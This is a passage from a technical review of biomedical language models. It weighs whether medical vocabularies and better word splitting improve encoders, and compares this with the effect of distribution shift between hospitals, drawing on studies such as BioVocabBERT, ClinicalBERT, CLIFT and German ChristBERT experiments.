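The first two scores look worse than they are. PubMedBERT's tokenizer gets no credit for keeping "nephrectomy" whole, because the reference divides the word in two, but Gu and colleagues want common terms to have whole entries. The competition's reference answers also restore standard spellings, dividing "intensive" into "intense" and "-ive". A tokenizer that can only cut words up can't produce the final "e" of "intense", which probably lowers all four scores.

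Language models cope well with ordinary English even though WordPiece splits it badly too. On the competition's English words, a WordPiece baseline scored 23.06, while the best system, which was allowed to restore spellings, scored 93.63.

### Building a vocabulary from medical word parts

To get better splits, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built the model that scored 74.1 by fine-tuning CANINE, a language model that reads individual characters. They trained it to label each character as the beginning of a part (B) or the inside of one (I). For "onconeural", which means related to both cancer and nerves, the correct labels are BIIIBIIIBI, giving onco, neur and al.

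They could not simply use CANINE as the tokenizer. It can cut an unfamiliar word into pieces that the encoder has never met and has no vectors for. They used it instead to build a fixed list:

1. They extracted every single word from the roughly 15 million concept phrases in UMLS.
2. CANINE divided these words, which produced about 250,000 different pieces.
3. They dropped pieces that occurred only once, leaving 55,580.
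4. They added BERT's original vocabulary, so that everyday English words would not break in odd places, and removed duplicates.

The final list has 80,181 tokens. BioVocabBERT's tokenizer applies it with BERT's longest-match procedure, which probably explains part of the drop from 74.1 to 48.5.

### Two encoders that differ in vocabulary

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues then trained two encoders on the same 4 billion words of text, originally prepared for BlueBERT. Both trained for 62,500 steps with 8,192 passages per step. One used PubMedBERT's list of 28,895 tokens and the other used the new list. This isolates the effect of the vocabulary better than Gu and colleagues' comparison, in which the starting weights also changed.

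They fine-tuned both encoders for named entity recognition on five datasets, first with all the labelled examples and then with only 1,000 or 500. The last three columns show how much higher the F1 score was with the new vocabulary.

| Dataset | PubMedBERT's vocabulary | BioVocabBERT | Lead, all examples | Lead, 1,000 examples | Lead, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 87.1 | 86.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
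| BC5-disease | 84.7 | 85.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| BC5-chem | 93.0 | 93.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 83.4 | 83.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| JNLPBA (genes) | 78.2 | 78.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

With all the examples, the new vocabulary raised F1 by an average of 0.3 points, although its splits matched the reference divisions far better. Scores varied by a similar amount across three fine-tuning runs of the same encoder, with standard deviations of up to 0.8 points.

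Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call this "almost exact parity", which is fair for training on all the examples. But the new vocabulary scores higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and its average lead grows from 0.3 points with all the examples to 0.4 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 500. Meaningful pieces may help a little when a developer has few labelled examples, particularly for gene names, which are often irregular. The evidence for this is thin because the scores for small training sets come from the development data, which researchers normally use to choose settings, rather than the final test sets.

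The second task was entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a medical database. The encoders received no labelled examples of this task, so the results depend directly on the vectors from pretraining. The encoder with the new vocabulary ranked the correct entry first slightly less often on NCBI-disease (87.6% against 88.5%) and BC5-disease (91.0% against 91.7%), but slightly more often on BC5-chem (95.4% against 95.3%) and MedMentions, a larger and more varied dataset (45.4% against 44.9%).

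A different change had a much larger effect. The original PubMedBERT scored 77.8% on NCBI-disease, 10.7 points below the new encoder, which has the same vocabulary. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that the new encoder did better because they left out BERT's next-sentence task.

### What happens to "neuromodulation"

PubMedBERT's tokenizer splits "neuromodulation", the adjustment of nerve activity, into neuromod and ##ulation, cutting "modulate" in the middle. To test whether this harms the model's representation of the word, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues searched the single words in UMLS for the five nearest to "neuromodulation", using two vectors.

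The first vector was the average of the two fragments' vectors before any layer had processed them. Its nearest neighbours were three close relatives ("neuromodulations", "neuromodulators" and "neuromodulator"), followed by "immunomodulation" and "immunoregulation". The tokenizer splits the last two into immunomod, ##ulation and immunoreg, ##ulation, so they share an ending with "neuromodulation", but they concern the immune system rather than nerves.

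The second vector was the full model's final vector for the special token that BERT-style encoders place at the start of every text. Developers often use this vector to represent the whole text. With it, the same three relatives came first, but the other two neighbours were now "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation". "Neuroexcitation" is the more informative of the two because it shares no fragments (neuro, ##exc and ##itation) with "neuromodulation". The model must have learned from context that neuromod and neuro both relate to nerves, although they are separate entries in its vocabulary.

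Something similar happens with "postinfectional", which the tokenizer splits into postin, ##fection and ##al. The fragments' neighbours include "postinjection" and "postinfusion", but the full model replaces these with words such as "superinfection".

The full model isn't always better. For "abdominopelvic", the fragments' neighbours include "abdominopelvis", the noun for the same region of the body. The full model's top five neighbours don't include that word, but do include "abdominocentesis", a puncture of the abdomen. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues show only seven such words, so the examples illustrate how a model can recover from a bad split, but not how often it does.

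### How layers put split words back together

Larger experiments on general English suggest that the recovery is real but incomplete. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, used BERT's vectors to rate how similar pairs of words are, and compared the ratings with scores from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. For nouns with a single meaning, the rank correlation was 0.49 when BERT kept both words whole, 0.41 when it split one and 0.43 when it split both. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed completely.)

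Split words started further behind whole words in BERT's early layers, then improved faster as the model processed the context. Some of the remaining gap could be because split words are rarer, but it persisted among words of similar frequency, at 0.52, 0.47 and 0.44. The exception was nouns with several meanings, which splitting did not harm.

Garí Soler and colleagues also found that where a word is split can matter. Among pairs of split nouns with several meanings, the correlation was 0.52 when the splits left the words' roots intact and 0.38 when they broke a root. For nouns with one meaning, it was slightly lower with intact roots (0.35) than with a broken one (0.40). They used BERT without fine-tuning, so a model trained for a particular task might close more of the gap.

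Kaplan and colleagues traced the rebuilding process in more detail in generative models. They found that in the first two or three layers, attention passes much information from a word's earlier fragments to its last one, but it passes little in later layers. In each layer, attention is followed by a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. These steps add information that makes the last fragment's vector resemble that of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues call the words a model can rebuild this way its "inner lexicon", which is larger than its vocabulary.

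Researchers tested whether Llama 2 depends on rebuilding split words by asking it for the capitals of countries. It answered 95% correctly when each country's name was a single token and 88% when they split the name in two. They then deleted the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, about 5% of the total, and accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number at random lowered it only to 74%. So the model makes up for most of the effect of splitting by rebuilding the word.

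Busigin and Pinter separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward step by copying parts of the computation from one word to another. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied the output of a single early attention step from "poor" into the processing of "error", the final vector moved about halfway towards "poor". Attention had carried over information about the first fragment, and the feed-forward step had combined it with the second.

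Longer words need more layers, but not in proportion to the number of pieces. By the same kind of measure, Llama 2, which has 32 layers, had done 80% of the rebuilding by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. This supports the idea that models can handle even heavily split terms. This may be harder for BERT, which has only 12 layers and learns a separate vector for each position in the text. Generative models that also learn position vectors took 5 to 10 layers to do what other generative models did in 1 to 5.

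A larger obstacle to applying these results to medicine is that Busigin and Pinter's artificially split words all have vocabulary entries, so the model had already learned a vector for each whole word. A drug name that the tokenizer always splits has no such vector. Busigin and Pinter say their method can't show whether technical terms go through the same process. Kaplan and colleagues did test words that the tokenizer always splits, and Llama 2 failed to rebuild the whole word in more than a fifth of cases.

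A model may not need to rebuild a drug name completely to use it. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that biomedical generative models spread information about a drug's group across several tokens rather than gathering it in the last one. Combining the tokens' vectors was enough to separate the drug groups even before the first layer. Some fragments of drug names must therefore carry medical information, probably because related drugs often share part of their names, as the beta blockers "atenolol" and "propranolol" do.

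### The position of the cuts and the number of pieces

BioVocabBERT's vocabulary is almost three times the size of PubMedBERT's, which complicates the comparison. A French experiment avoids this problem by giving every model a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) trained 16 encoders on the same 1.1 billion words of French medical text. They used two methods to build vocabularies from each of four bodies of text, and made two versions of each vocabulary. One version included a hand-made list of about 600 medical word parts, such as "céphal-" (head) and "-thérapie" (treatment), which the tokenizer had to use wherever they occurred.

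The added word parts improved the splits but did not reliably improve the encoders. With a byte-pair vocabulary built from French medical text, the share of 150 medical terms that the tokenizer divided correctly rose from 21.3% to 34.6%, while the average entity recognition score fell from 63.92 to 63.75. With a vocabulary built from French Wikipedia using SentencePiece, another common method, correct divisions rose from 18.0% to 34.0% and the score fell from 64.06 to 62.00. Across all 23 tasks, the word parts helped in roughly a quarter of cases.

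Studies of other languages also find little benefit from splitting words into meaningful parts. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, compared how well tokenizers do this with how well the models perform. Their analysis explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance, and better splits were associated with slightly lower scores. Languages differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), on Telugu, Hindi and English, reports a benefit on tasks about sentence structure but none on other tasks once the analysis accounts for the type of tokenizer.

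The number of pieces may matter more than their meaning. Labrak and colleagues found that encoders tended to score higher when their tokenizers produced fewer pieces per word, with an average correlation of −0.48 across the tasks. Making tokenizers use meaningful word parts usually increased the number of pieces, which may be why it sometimes lowered scores.

The correlation depends a good deal on one extreme case, in which Labrak and colleagues applied vocabularies built from English PubMed articles to French text. The byte-pair version split French words into 2.30 pieces on average, compared with 1.39 for the French medical vocabulary, but its average entity recognition score was only 1.3 points lower. Like Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, they conclude that pretraining compensates well for poor splits.

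### How far the argument reaches

The BioVocabBERT experiment is good evidence that an encoder with a medical vocabulary gains little from more meaningful splits, but it does not show that a general vocabulary works as well as a medical one. Both vocabularies it tested contained thousands of biomedical words and word parts, so neither encoder relied on BERT's vocabulary alone. The results are therefore consistent with Gu and colleagues' argument that BERT's vocabulary cuts medical text into too many pieces. *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared general and medical vocabularies directly on radiology reports, and found that pretraining largely closed the gap between them on two datasets but left a wide gap on the third.

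Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The competition's word list was not designed for judging medical tokenizers. Their own tokenizer still falls far short of the character model, so a much better one might bring a sudden improvement, although they don't expect it. They also did not study the larger vocabulary's effect in depth. Earlier work suggests that larger vocabularies help slightly, which would favour BioVocabBERT and make its failure to do better more convincing.

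All five entity recognition datasets consist of research abstracts, so they hardly test shorthand or misspellings, which can turn a word familiar to the model into a sequence of fragments that did not appear in its training data.

Common terms also dominate the datasets, so a weakness on rare ones would hardly affect the scores. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore tested the effect of word frequency separately. They sorted words from the training text into frequency bands, took 10,000 occurrences from each band, and had the encoder guess each hidden word from its sentence.

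The two encoders performed about equally well except on words in the two highest frequency bands. BioVocabBERT did better on words with a frequency of 500 to 5,000, and the encoder with PubMedBERT's vocabulary did better on words above that. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues think this is probably because many of the most common words are single tokens in PubMedBERT's vocabulary, which biases the model towards guessing them. This bias helps when the hidden word is very common but hurts when it is somewhat less common.

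The result for rare words is more important. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had hoped that a part such as "nephr" would help the model apply what it learned from common kidney terms to rare ones, but BioVocabBERT had no clear advantage in the lower frequency bands. However, the test sentences came from the text that both encoders had trained on, so the test doesn't show how either would handle a rare term in new writing.

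The compensation argument is also weakest in principle for rare words, because a model can learn what a sequence of fragments means only if the sequence appears often enough in its training data. *Prompt Combines Paraphrase* (2022) argues that most of a rare biomedical word's meaning is lost when a tokenizer splits it into common pieces, and proposes adding a plain-language paraphrase after the word. One of its examples is "afebrile", meaning without fever, which the large version of BERT splits into af, ##eb, ##ril, ##e. Doctors often write the word, but a model trained on Wikipedia and books will rarely have encountered it.

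## The case that unfamiliar writing and settings matter more than vocabulary

People who take the third view think most failures on clinical text happen because models have seen too little text like it. They argue that hospital notes differ from the training text in what words mean, in style and in the patients described, and that these differences do more harm than badly split words. For example, giving "afebrile" its own entry in BERT's vocabulary would not teach the model what the word means, because BERT would still have seen very few sentences that contain it.

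Clinical notes differ from scientific writing in their misspellings, abbreviations and non-standard grammar. Rohanian, Nouriborji and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight transformers for clinical natural language processing*, also list personal styles and words from different languages. An eye specialist's letter has little in common with a nurse's entry from intensive care, and Harrigian, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *An Eye on Clinical BERT*, warn against treating clinical text as one kind of writing. If they are right, a model should lose accuracy when it is used at a new hospital, even though its vocabulary stays the same, and training on one hospital's notes should bring little benefit at another.

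### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a developer trains a model at hospital A and installs it at hospital B. Let x be a piece of text and y its correct label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that text with that label at hospital A. Distribution shift means that this probability is different at hospital B. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

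Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

| What changes | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input, P(x) | Covariate shift | Staff at A write "shortness of breath" and staff at B write "SOB" |
| How often each label occurs, P(y) | Prevalence shift | Pneumonia is common in intensive care and rare in an eye clinic |
| The correct label for a given text, P(y given x) | Concept shift | At B, the first of two eyesight readings always belongs to the right eye; A has no such rule |

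A move between hospitals usually involves all three. Prevalence shift alone can sharply lower an F1 score. Suppose a model finds 90% of the notes that describe pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of all notes describe pneumonia, its precision and F1 are both 90%. If only one note in 20 does, most of its flags are false alarms, so precision falls to 32% and F1 to 47%. The writing has not changed, and a better vocabulary would not prevent the drop.

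A lower score on a new test set can also have causes other than a shift. Pal (2023), in *CLIFT*, a study of clinical question answering, separates them with this identity, where L is the model's average error:

L(old test) − L(new test) = [L(old test) − L(old source)] + [L(old source) − L(new source)] + [L(new source) − L(new test)]

"Source" means all the text that a hospital could produce, and "test" means the sample that researchers drew from it. The first bracket measures how far developers have tuned the model to the old test set, the middle bracket measures the effect of the shift, and the last measures chance variation in the new sample. Researchers can observe only the left-hand side, so a drop in score gives just a rough idea of the middle bracket.

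### Familiar words with different meanings

A model can misread a word that its tokenizer leaves whole. In general writing, "discharge" often refers to electricity or to leaving the army. In hospital notes it usually means that a patient is going home, and sometimes fluid from a wound. "SOB" is an insult in most writing and short for "shortness of breath" on a ward. Giving either term its own vocabulary entry would not determine which meaning applies.

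Harrigian and colleagues give another example, "aggressive", which can describe a treatment or a patient's behaviour. Their sample eye note also mentions a patient's "vacation to MI". A search pattern matched "MI" as a heart attack (myocardial infarction), and a human annotator had to reject the match because "MI" meant Michigan.

Alsentzer and colleagues looked at how training on hospital notes changes the vectors for such words. They took three words from each of three categories (diseases, hospital operations and general English) and listed the words with the most similar vectors. For "discharge", BioBERT's nearest words were "admission", "wave" and "sight", and only the first relates to hospitals. In ClinicalBERT, all the nearest words fit the context of hospital operations. The two models hardly differed on the general words.

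BioBERT and ClinicalBERT share BERT's vocabulary, so the change in "discharge" must come from the training text. Nine hand-picked words can't show how common such changes are, or whether they improve results on a task.

### What ClinicalBERT gained from hospital notes

Alsentzer and colleagues also tested the models on five sets of hospital text. One, MedNLI, tests inference. Two test concept extraction, a form of named entity recognition that marks medical problems, tests and treatments. The other two test de-identification, finding names and other details that could identify a patient. Scores are accuracy for MedNLI and strict F1 for the rest.

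| Test set | BERT | BERT + notes | BioBERT | BioBERT + notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 77.6 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Concept extraction, 2010 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Concept extraction, 2012 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| De-identification, 2006 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| De-identification, 2014 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.5 |

Training BERT on hospital notes raised its scores on inference and concept extraction by 2.6 to 3.2 points without changing its vocabulary. This partly supports the view that unfamiliar writing and settings matter more than vocabulary. But BioBERT gained 3.0 to 3.2 points on the same tests from training on research abstracts, which contain none of the shorthand or broken grammar of hospital notes. Training BioBERT on notes as well added 1.9 points on MedNLI, 0.7 on the 2010 set and nothing on the 2012 set. Much of the improvement over BERT therefore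 seems to have come from medical knowledge available in either kind of text, and less from exposure to clinical style.

Training on the notes did not help with de-identification, and BERT's score on the 2006 set fell by 2.4 points. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute this to the way the training notes protect privacy. The MIMIC database replaces every name with a marker, so ClinicalBERT trained on two million notes without a single realistic name. The de-identification tests use invented but realistic names, which the model was therefore badly prepared to find.

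The explanation is plausible, and the failure has nothing to do with fragments of medical words. But Alsentzer and colleagues did not test the explanation. They suggest putting invented names into the training notes, which would show whether the model regains the lost points.

### Training and testing on one hospital's notes

MIMIC's notes come from intensive care at one hospital in Boston, and many public test sets, including MedNLI, draw on the same notes because hospitals can rarely share their records. Alsentzer and colleagues did not remove the test notes from ClinicalBERT's training text, though they expected the effect to be negligible because the collection is so large. Even when no test notes appear in its training text, a model trained on MIMIC has an advantage on a MIMIC test that it may not have elsewhere.

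Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* using T5, a Google model that both reads and writes text. They compared the general T5 with FLAN-T5, which had extra training on many labelled tasks, and with a version they call MIMIC-T5, which other researchers had trained from scratch on MIMIC notes with a vocabulary built from those notes. If vocabulary were the main obstacle, MIMIC-T5 should have an advantage on notes from any hospital.

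| Test set | Source of text | T5 | FLAN-T5 | MIMIC-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI (inference) | MIMIC | 84.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| RadQA (questions on radiology reports) | MIMIC | 68.7 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| CLIP (sorting sentences by topic) | MIMIC | 62.4 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| HoC (classifying cancer abstracts) | PubMed | 84.8 | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| BC5-disease | PubMed | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.2 |
| NCBI-disease | PubMed | 84.6 | 84.4 | 79.1 |

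MIMIC-T5 came first on all three MIMIC tests and last on all three PubMed tests. Its lead over FLAN-T5 was statistically significant only on RadQA. Li and colleagues then tested how well the models detected stigmatising language about patients in notes from another hospital system, covering five specialties from surgery to paediatrics. The clinical models did worse than the general ones on these notes. Li and colleagues conclude that existing clinical T5 models have overfitted to the few datasets available.

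This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because a vocabulary made from clinical notes did not protect MIMIC-T5 when the hospital changed. The choice of task weakens the evidence somewhat, because stigmatising language depends more on the tone of ordinary words than on medical terms, which may favour a model trained on general text.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, the 2023 study that produced MIMIC-T5, had reached the more favourable conclusion that models trained on about 1.2 billion words of MIMIC notes can outperform larger general ones. Both findings can be true, since Li and colleagues also found gains on MIMIC. The two studies differ on how far those gains carry over to other hospitals.

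Some models do transfer to unfamiliar notes. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) describes models that learned to predict diagnoses from MIMIC notes. Without further training, they scored about as well on 1,118 notes from other sources, despite differences in structure and writing style. The test was fairly forgiving because it covered only five diagnosis codes and used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. Unlike F1, this measure does not fall just because a condition becomes rarer.

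Few developers test for such problems. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 biomedical models, including text and image models. Only 9.8% had reported results on data from external sites, and 31.4% had no robustness tests. For another third, the evidence of robustness was consistent scores across several datasets, which is weak evidence because nobody knows how those datasets are related.

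*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) still relies on MIMIC-III and lists the fact that the data come from a single hospital as a limitation. It also notes that OpenAI does not disclose the training data of GPT-5 or gpt-oss-120b. Either model may have been trained on MIMIC or work derived from it, so MIMIC notes may not be new to it.

### Clinical questions about new notes

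Pal's study shows the largest drops. He fine-tuned 12 models on emrQA, a set of questions that a model answers by picking out passages from patient records. He then built five new test sets from MIMIC notes, with 7,500 questions in total, on medication, heart disease, cancer, obesity and smoking. Human experts checked the questions and answers. The scores below are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

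| Model | emrQA | Medication | Heart | Cancer | Obesity | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 91.7 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 26.9 | 14.7 | 44.8 |
| RoBERTa, already trained on general questions | 89.8 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 45.2 |
| BlueBERT, trained on MIMIC notes | 89.2 | 19.2 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 45.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 87.0 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 14.2 | 36.9 |

Scores dropped by 43.8 to 77.1 points across all 12 models, including PubMedBERT, which had the most medical vocabulary in the table. PubMedBERT had the best score on emrQA but did worse than RoBERTa on all five new sets.

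Familiarity with the notes did not prevent the drop in performance either, which is some evidence against the third view. ClinicalBERT and this version of BlueBERT had both trained on MIMIC, the source of the new test notes, but their performance fell about as much as the other models'. They had not seen the new question-answering data, which differs from emrQA in ways that have little to do with medicine.

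The emrQA questions that Pal used for training and the original test come from 219 templates applied to fewer than 700 notes, so a model can score well by learning the templates. Correct answers average about 10 tokens in emrQA and about 4 in the new sets. A model that has learned to return ten words will lose points even when it finds the right passage. If its answer contains all four correct words and six others, precision is 40%, recall is 100% and F1 is 57%. Pal also lowercased the new notes, removed their punctuation and spelled out some abbreviations.

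CLIFT is therefore good evidence that a high score on one clinical dataset does little to predict the score on another. All the new notes come from the same hospital, so it is weak evidence of how scores vary between hospitals.

### Disease names in Japanese notes

Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, designed a test that can separate a doctor's writing style from the patient's illness. They asked ten physicians from different institutions to rewrite the same ten cases, of the kind used in medical board exams, as they would in their own hospitals, producing 100 progress notes. They fine-tuned two models to mark disease names, using 80% of 148 published case reports, and tested them on the remaining reports and the progress notes.

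| Model | Case reports to case reports | Case reports to notes | Notes to notes | Notes to case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | 73.7 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 78.4 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |

BERT lost 13.9 points when trained on case reports and tested on progress notes, and 24.2 points in the other direction. The loss comes from the mismatch between training and test text, not just from progress notes being harder to read, since BERT scored higher on them than on case reports when it had trained on them. Llama 3.1, a much larger generative model, lost 8.6 and 14.7 points in the same two tests.

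Both models' scores varied more between illnesses than between physicians. Llama's scores were fairly steady across the ten physicians, while BERT, the smaller model, did very badly on a few physicians' notes. So writing style matters, at least for BERT, but the medical content of the notes matters more.

BERT's mistakes were mainly marking things that were not diseases. It found slightly more of the true disease names than Llama (recall of 70.7 against 68.9), but its precision was 51.8 against Llama's 70.8. For example, it marked "platelets" and "tumour markers" as diseases. These are common medical terms, and BERT seems not to have learned to tell test results from diagnoses in progress notes. Some other errors could involve tokenization. In a sentence about a nutritional disorder, BERT missed the disorder and marked "Hb8", the beginning of a blood result written "Hb8.1g/dl".

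The physicians wrote these notes for the study, so the notes may be tidier than those written during a shift. Shimizu and colleagues also did not test an encoder trained on medical text, whose performance might have dropped less.

### Moving between eye clinics

Eye clinic notes are a good test of clinical encoders because they differ so much from intensive care notes. Harrigian and colleagues labelled notes from 736 visits to an American hospital system's eye clinics. Their 14 tasks included deciding which eye a condition affects, how severe it is and whether it is still active. They compared BERT with ClinicalBERT, using an F1 score that weights rare and common labels equally.

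After fine-tuning, BERT averaged 75 and ClinicalBERT 74, so ClinicalBERT's training on two million intensive care notes brought no benefit. The researchers then trained both encoders further on about 192 million tokens of unlabelled notes from their own eye clinics before fine-tuning them. Both averages rose to 82, and BERT's score for naming the affected eye rose from 84 to 92. A subset of 16,384 samples gave about the same average improvement as the full collection, so a hospital may not need a huge archive to adapt a model.

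This is the clearest support for the third view among the encoder studies. All the models used BERT's vocabulary, and only notes from the right setting improved scores, by 7 or 8 points. But these results come from one hospital system, and other work on eye disease conflicts with them. *Identify diabetic retinopathy-related clinical concepts and their attributes* reports that a BERT trained on MIMIC did best at finding concepts in 536 retinal imaging reports, with a lenient F1 of 96.45, and that models trained on MIMIC beat those trained on general English. Imaging reports are narrower than the progress notes and problem lists that Harrigian and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

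Training on local notes doesn't always help either. *EyeNote*, a doctoral researcher's account of work at Moorfields Eye Hospital in the UK, describes an encoder called EyeBERT, trained on 5.8 million of the hospital's letters. On a test of marking symptoms and diseases in Moorfields letters, the version that started from PubMedBERT scored 52.8, below PubMedBERT's 55.5. A version trained from scratch scored 46.5, about the same as ordinary BERT. The researcher suspects the training was too small, since EyeBERT processed 8 passages per step and PubMedBERT 8,192. The letters also repeat a limited range of words, so EyeBERT had less to learn from them than one would expect from 5.8 million letters.

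The same account compares notes from two hospitals, Moorfields and Stanford's eye institute in California. The task was to mark measurements of eyesight, such as "6/6". Stanford's notes follow templates, while clinicians at Moorfields write freely.

| Model | F1 on Stanford notes | F1 on Moorfields notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-type model trained at Stanford | 94.3 | 50.2 |
| BERT-type model trained at Moorfields | 20.4 | 42.7 |
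| One model trained across both hospitals | 94.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights), given five examples | 37.5 | 66.0 |

The Stanford model lost 44 points at Moorfields. Missing medical words can hardly explain this, because the measurements consist largely of digits, slashes and a few standard phrases. But unfamiliar writing doesn't explain the whole loss either. The Stanford model still beat the model trained at Moorfields on only 254 notes, and training across both hospitals recovered only 4 of the 44 points.

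Much of the rest may come from differences in where the two hospitals' labels for a measurement begin and end. A second model, trained on data from both hospitals, scored 51.9 on Moorfields notes under strict scoring and 84.4 when partial overlaps counted. It found most of the measurements but often didn't mark exactly the same words as the Moorfields annotators. That is closer to concept shift than to a failure to recognize measurements. Llama 3, a much larger model, did well on free text and badly on templates, the opposite of the Stanford model, so greater size did not remove the effect of the setting.

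### New settings also bring new words

One objection to the third view is that a new hospital changes the vocabulary too. Harrigian and colleagues' sample note mentions "Eylea", a drug that doctors inject into the eye. Intensive care staff have little reason to write the name, so it should be rare in ClinicalBERT's training data, and a vocabulary drawn from Wikipedia and books is unlikely to include it. If the model makes an error on a sentence about Eylea, the cause could be the splitting of the name into fragments, the shortage of training text about the drug, or both. Words missing from the vocabulary are part of the change in P(x), so vocabulary mismatch is one of the ways that covariate shift causes errors.

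Most studies across hospitals can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of unfamiliar writing and settings. BERT and ClinicalBERT split words with the same vocabulary, so comparing them shows what the training text contributes but not whether a better vocabulary would have reduced the loss in performance. The Moorfields results include models with different vocabularies but are hard to interpret. PubMedBERT beat BioBERT by 4.9 points on the hospital's letters and by 26.2 on published case reports about eyes. The two models scored only 0.8 points apart on BLURB, so something other than vocabulary probably held BioBERT back on the case reports.

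Harrigian and colleagues varied the vocabulary in one experiment, training two encoders from random weights on their eye notes. One averaged 77 with BERT's vocabulary, and the other averaged 81 with a vocabulary built from the notes. The uncertainty ranges overlap (73 to 81 and 78 to 84), but a gain of 4 points is larger than most gains in the research on abstracts. This suggests that a local vocabulary helps a model that learns only from local notes. The advantage disappeared when the model had already been trained on other text, since ordinary BERT reached 82 with its general vocabulary after further training on the same notes.

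Both encoders were tested on notes from the hospital system that supplied the training text. To find out how much of the performance lost in a move to a new hospital comes from word splitting, researchers would have to test such a pair at a second hospital as well. If vocabulary is responsible, the encoder whose vocabulary better suits the new notes should lose fewer points.

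## Whether a medical vocabulary helps when the training text is the same

A fair test, unlike the PubMedBERT comparison, would train two models that differ only in the text used to build their vocabularies. Both would have the same starting weights, medical training text, amount of computation and vocabulary size.

No comparison can fully meet this standard, because a medical vocabulary turns the same text into fewer tokens, so two models can't train on both the same text and the same number of tokens. For *TokSuite* (2025), Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 general-purpose models that differ only in their tokenizers. The model with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama got through a set amount of text in 100,000 training steps, while the one with the Comma tokenizer needed 161,938. If researchers fix the number of steps instead, the model whose vocabulary fits the text better trains on more text.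 This is a benefit of the vocabulary, but it is separate from representing each word better.

Scores also depend partly on chance, through a model's random starting weights and the random elements of fine-tuning, so a careful test repeats both the initial training and the fine-tuning. Altıntaş and colleagues trained two extra models from different starting weights to check that their results held. None of the medical studies below reports doing this, though some repeat the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation.

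Counting tokens cannot replace such tests. An analysis that draws on the same 14 models found that no single tokenizer feature reliably predicts how well a model performs on downstream tasks (*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, 2026).

### German hospital letters and guidelines

*The Word and the Way*, a German study from 2026, comes closest to the standard. Its corpus is 13.5 gigabytes of German medical text, about 1.8 billion words. The largest part, 39%, is American discharge summaries that a Llama model translated from English. The rest includes journals, theses and health websites.

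The ChristBERT family of models includes two encoders trained on this text from random weights. One uses the vocabulary of GeistBERT, a general German encoder, and the other uses a vocabulary built from the medical text. Both vocabularies have 52,009 tokens, and both encoders trained for 100,000 steps with 8,192 passages per step. The scores below are F1.

| Test set | Task | General vocabulary | Medical vocabulary | Difference |
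|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONCO150 | Marking entities in cancer discharge summaries | 82.09 | 84.74 | +2.65 |
| CARDIO:DE | Marking drug details in cardiology letters | 89.13 | 90.40 | +1.27 |
| GGPONC | Marking entities in oncology guidelines | 77.05 | 77.00 | −0.05 |
| CLEF | Assigning disease codes to summaries of animal studies | 89.22 | 88.28 | −0.94 |
| JSynCC | Assigning case reports to medical specialties | 94.61 | 92.22 | −2.39 |

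The medical vocabulary raised scores on hospital letters, made no difference on edited guidelines and lowered scores on both classification tasks. The developers suggest that entity recognition depends on specialised terms and exact word boundaries, while classification depends more on a document's general meaning.

The scores for individual entity types give this explanation some support. In the cardiology letters, F1 rose from 83.7 to 91.1 for drug names and from 87.8 to 90.4 for active ingredients. It fell from 97.2 to 95.5 for strengths, which consist largely of numbers. But there were fewer than 80 drug names in the test, so the rise of 7.4 points comes from a few of them. In the oncology guidelines, which have far more labelled entities, the score for drugs barely changed (81.7 and 81.5).

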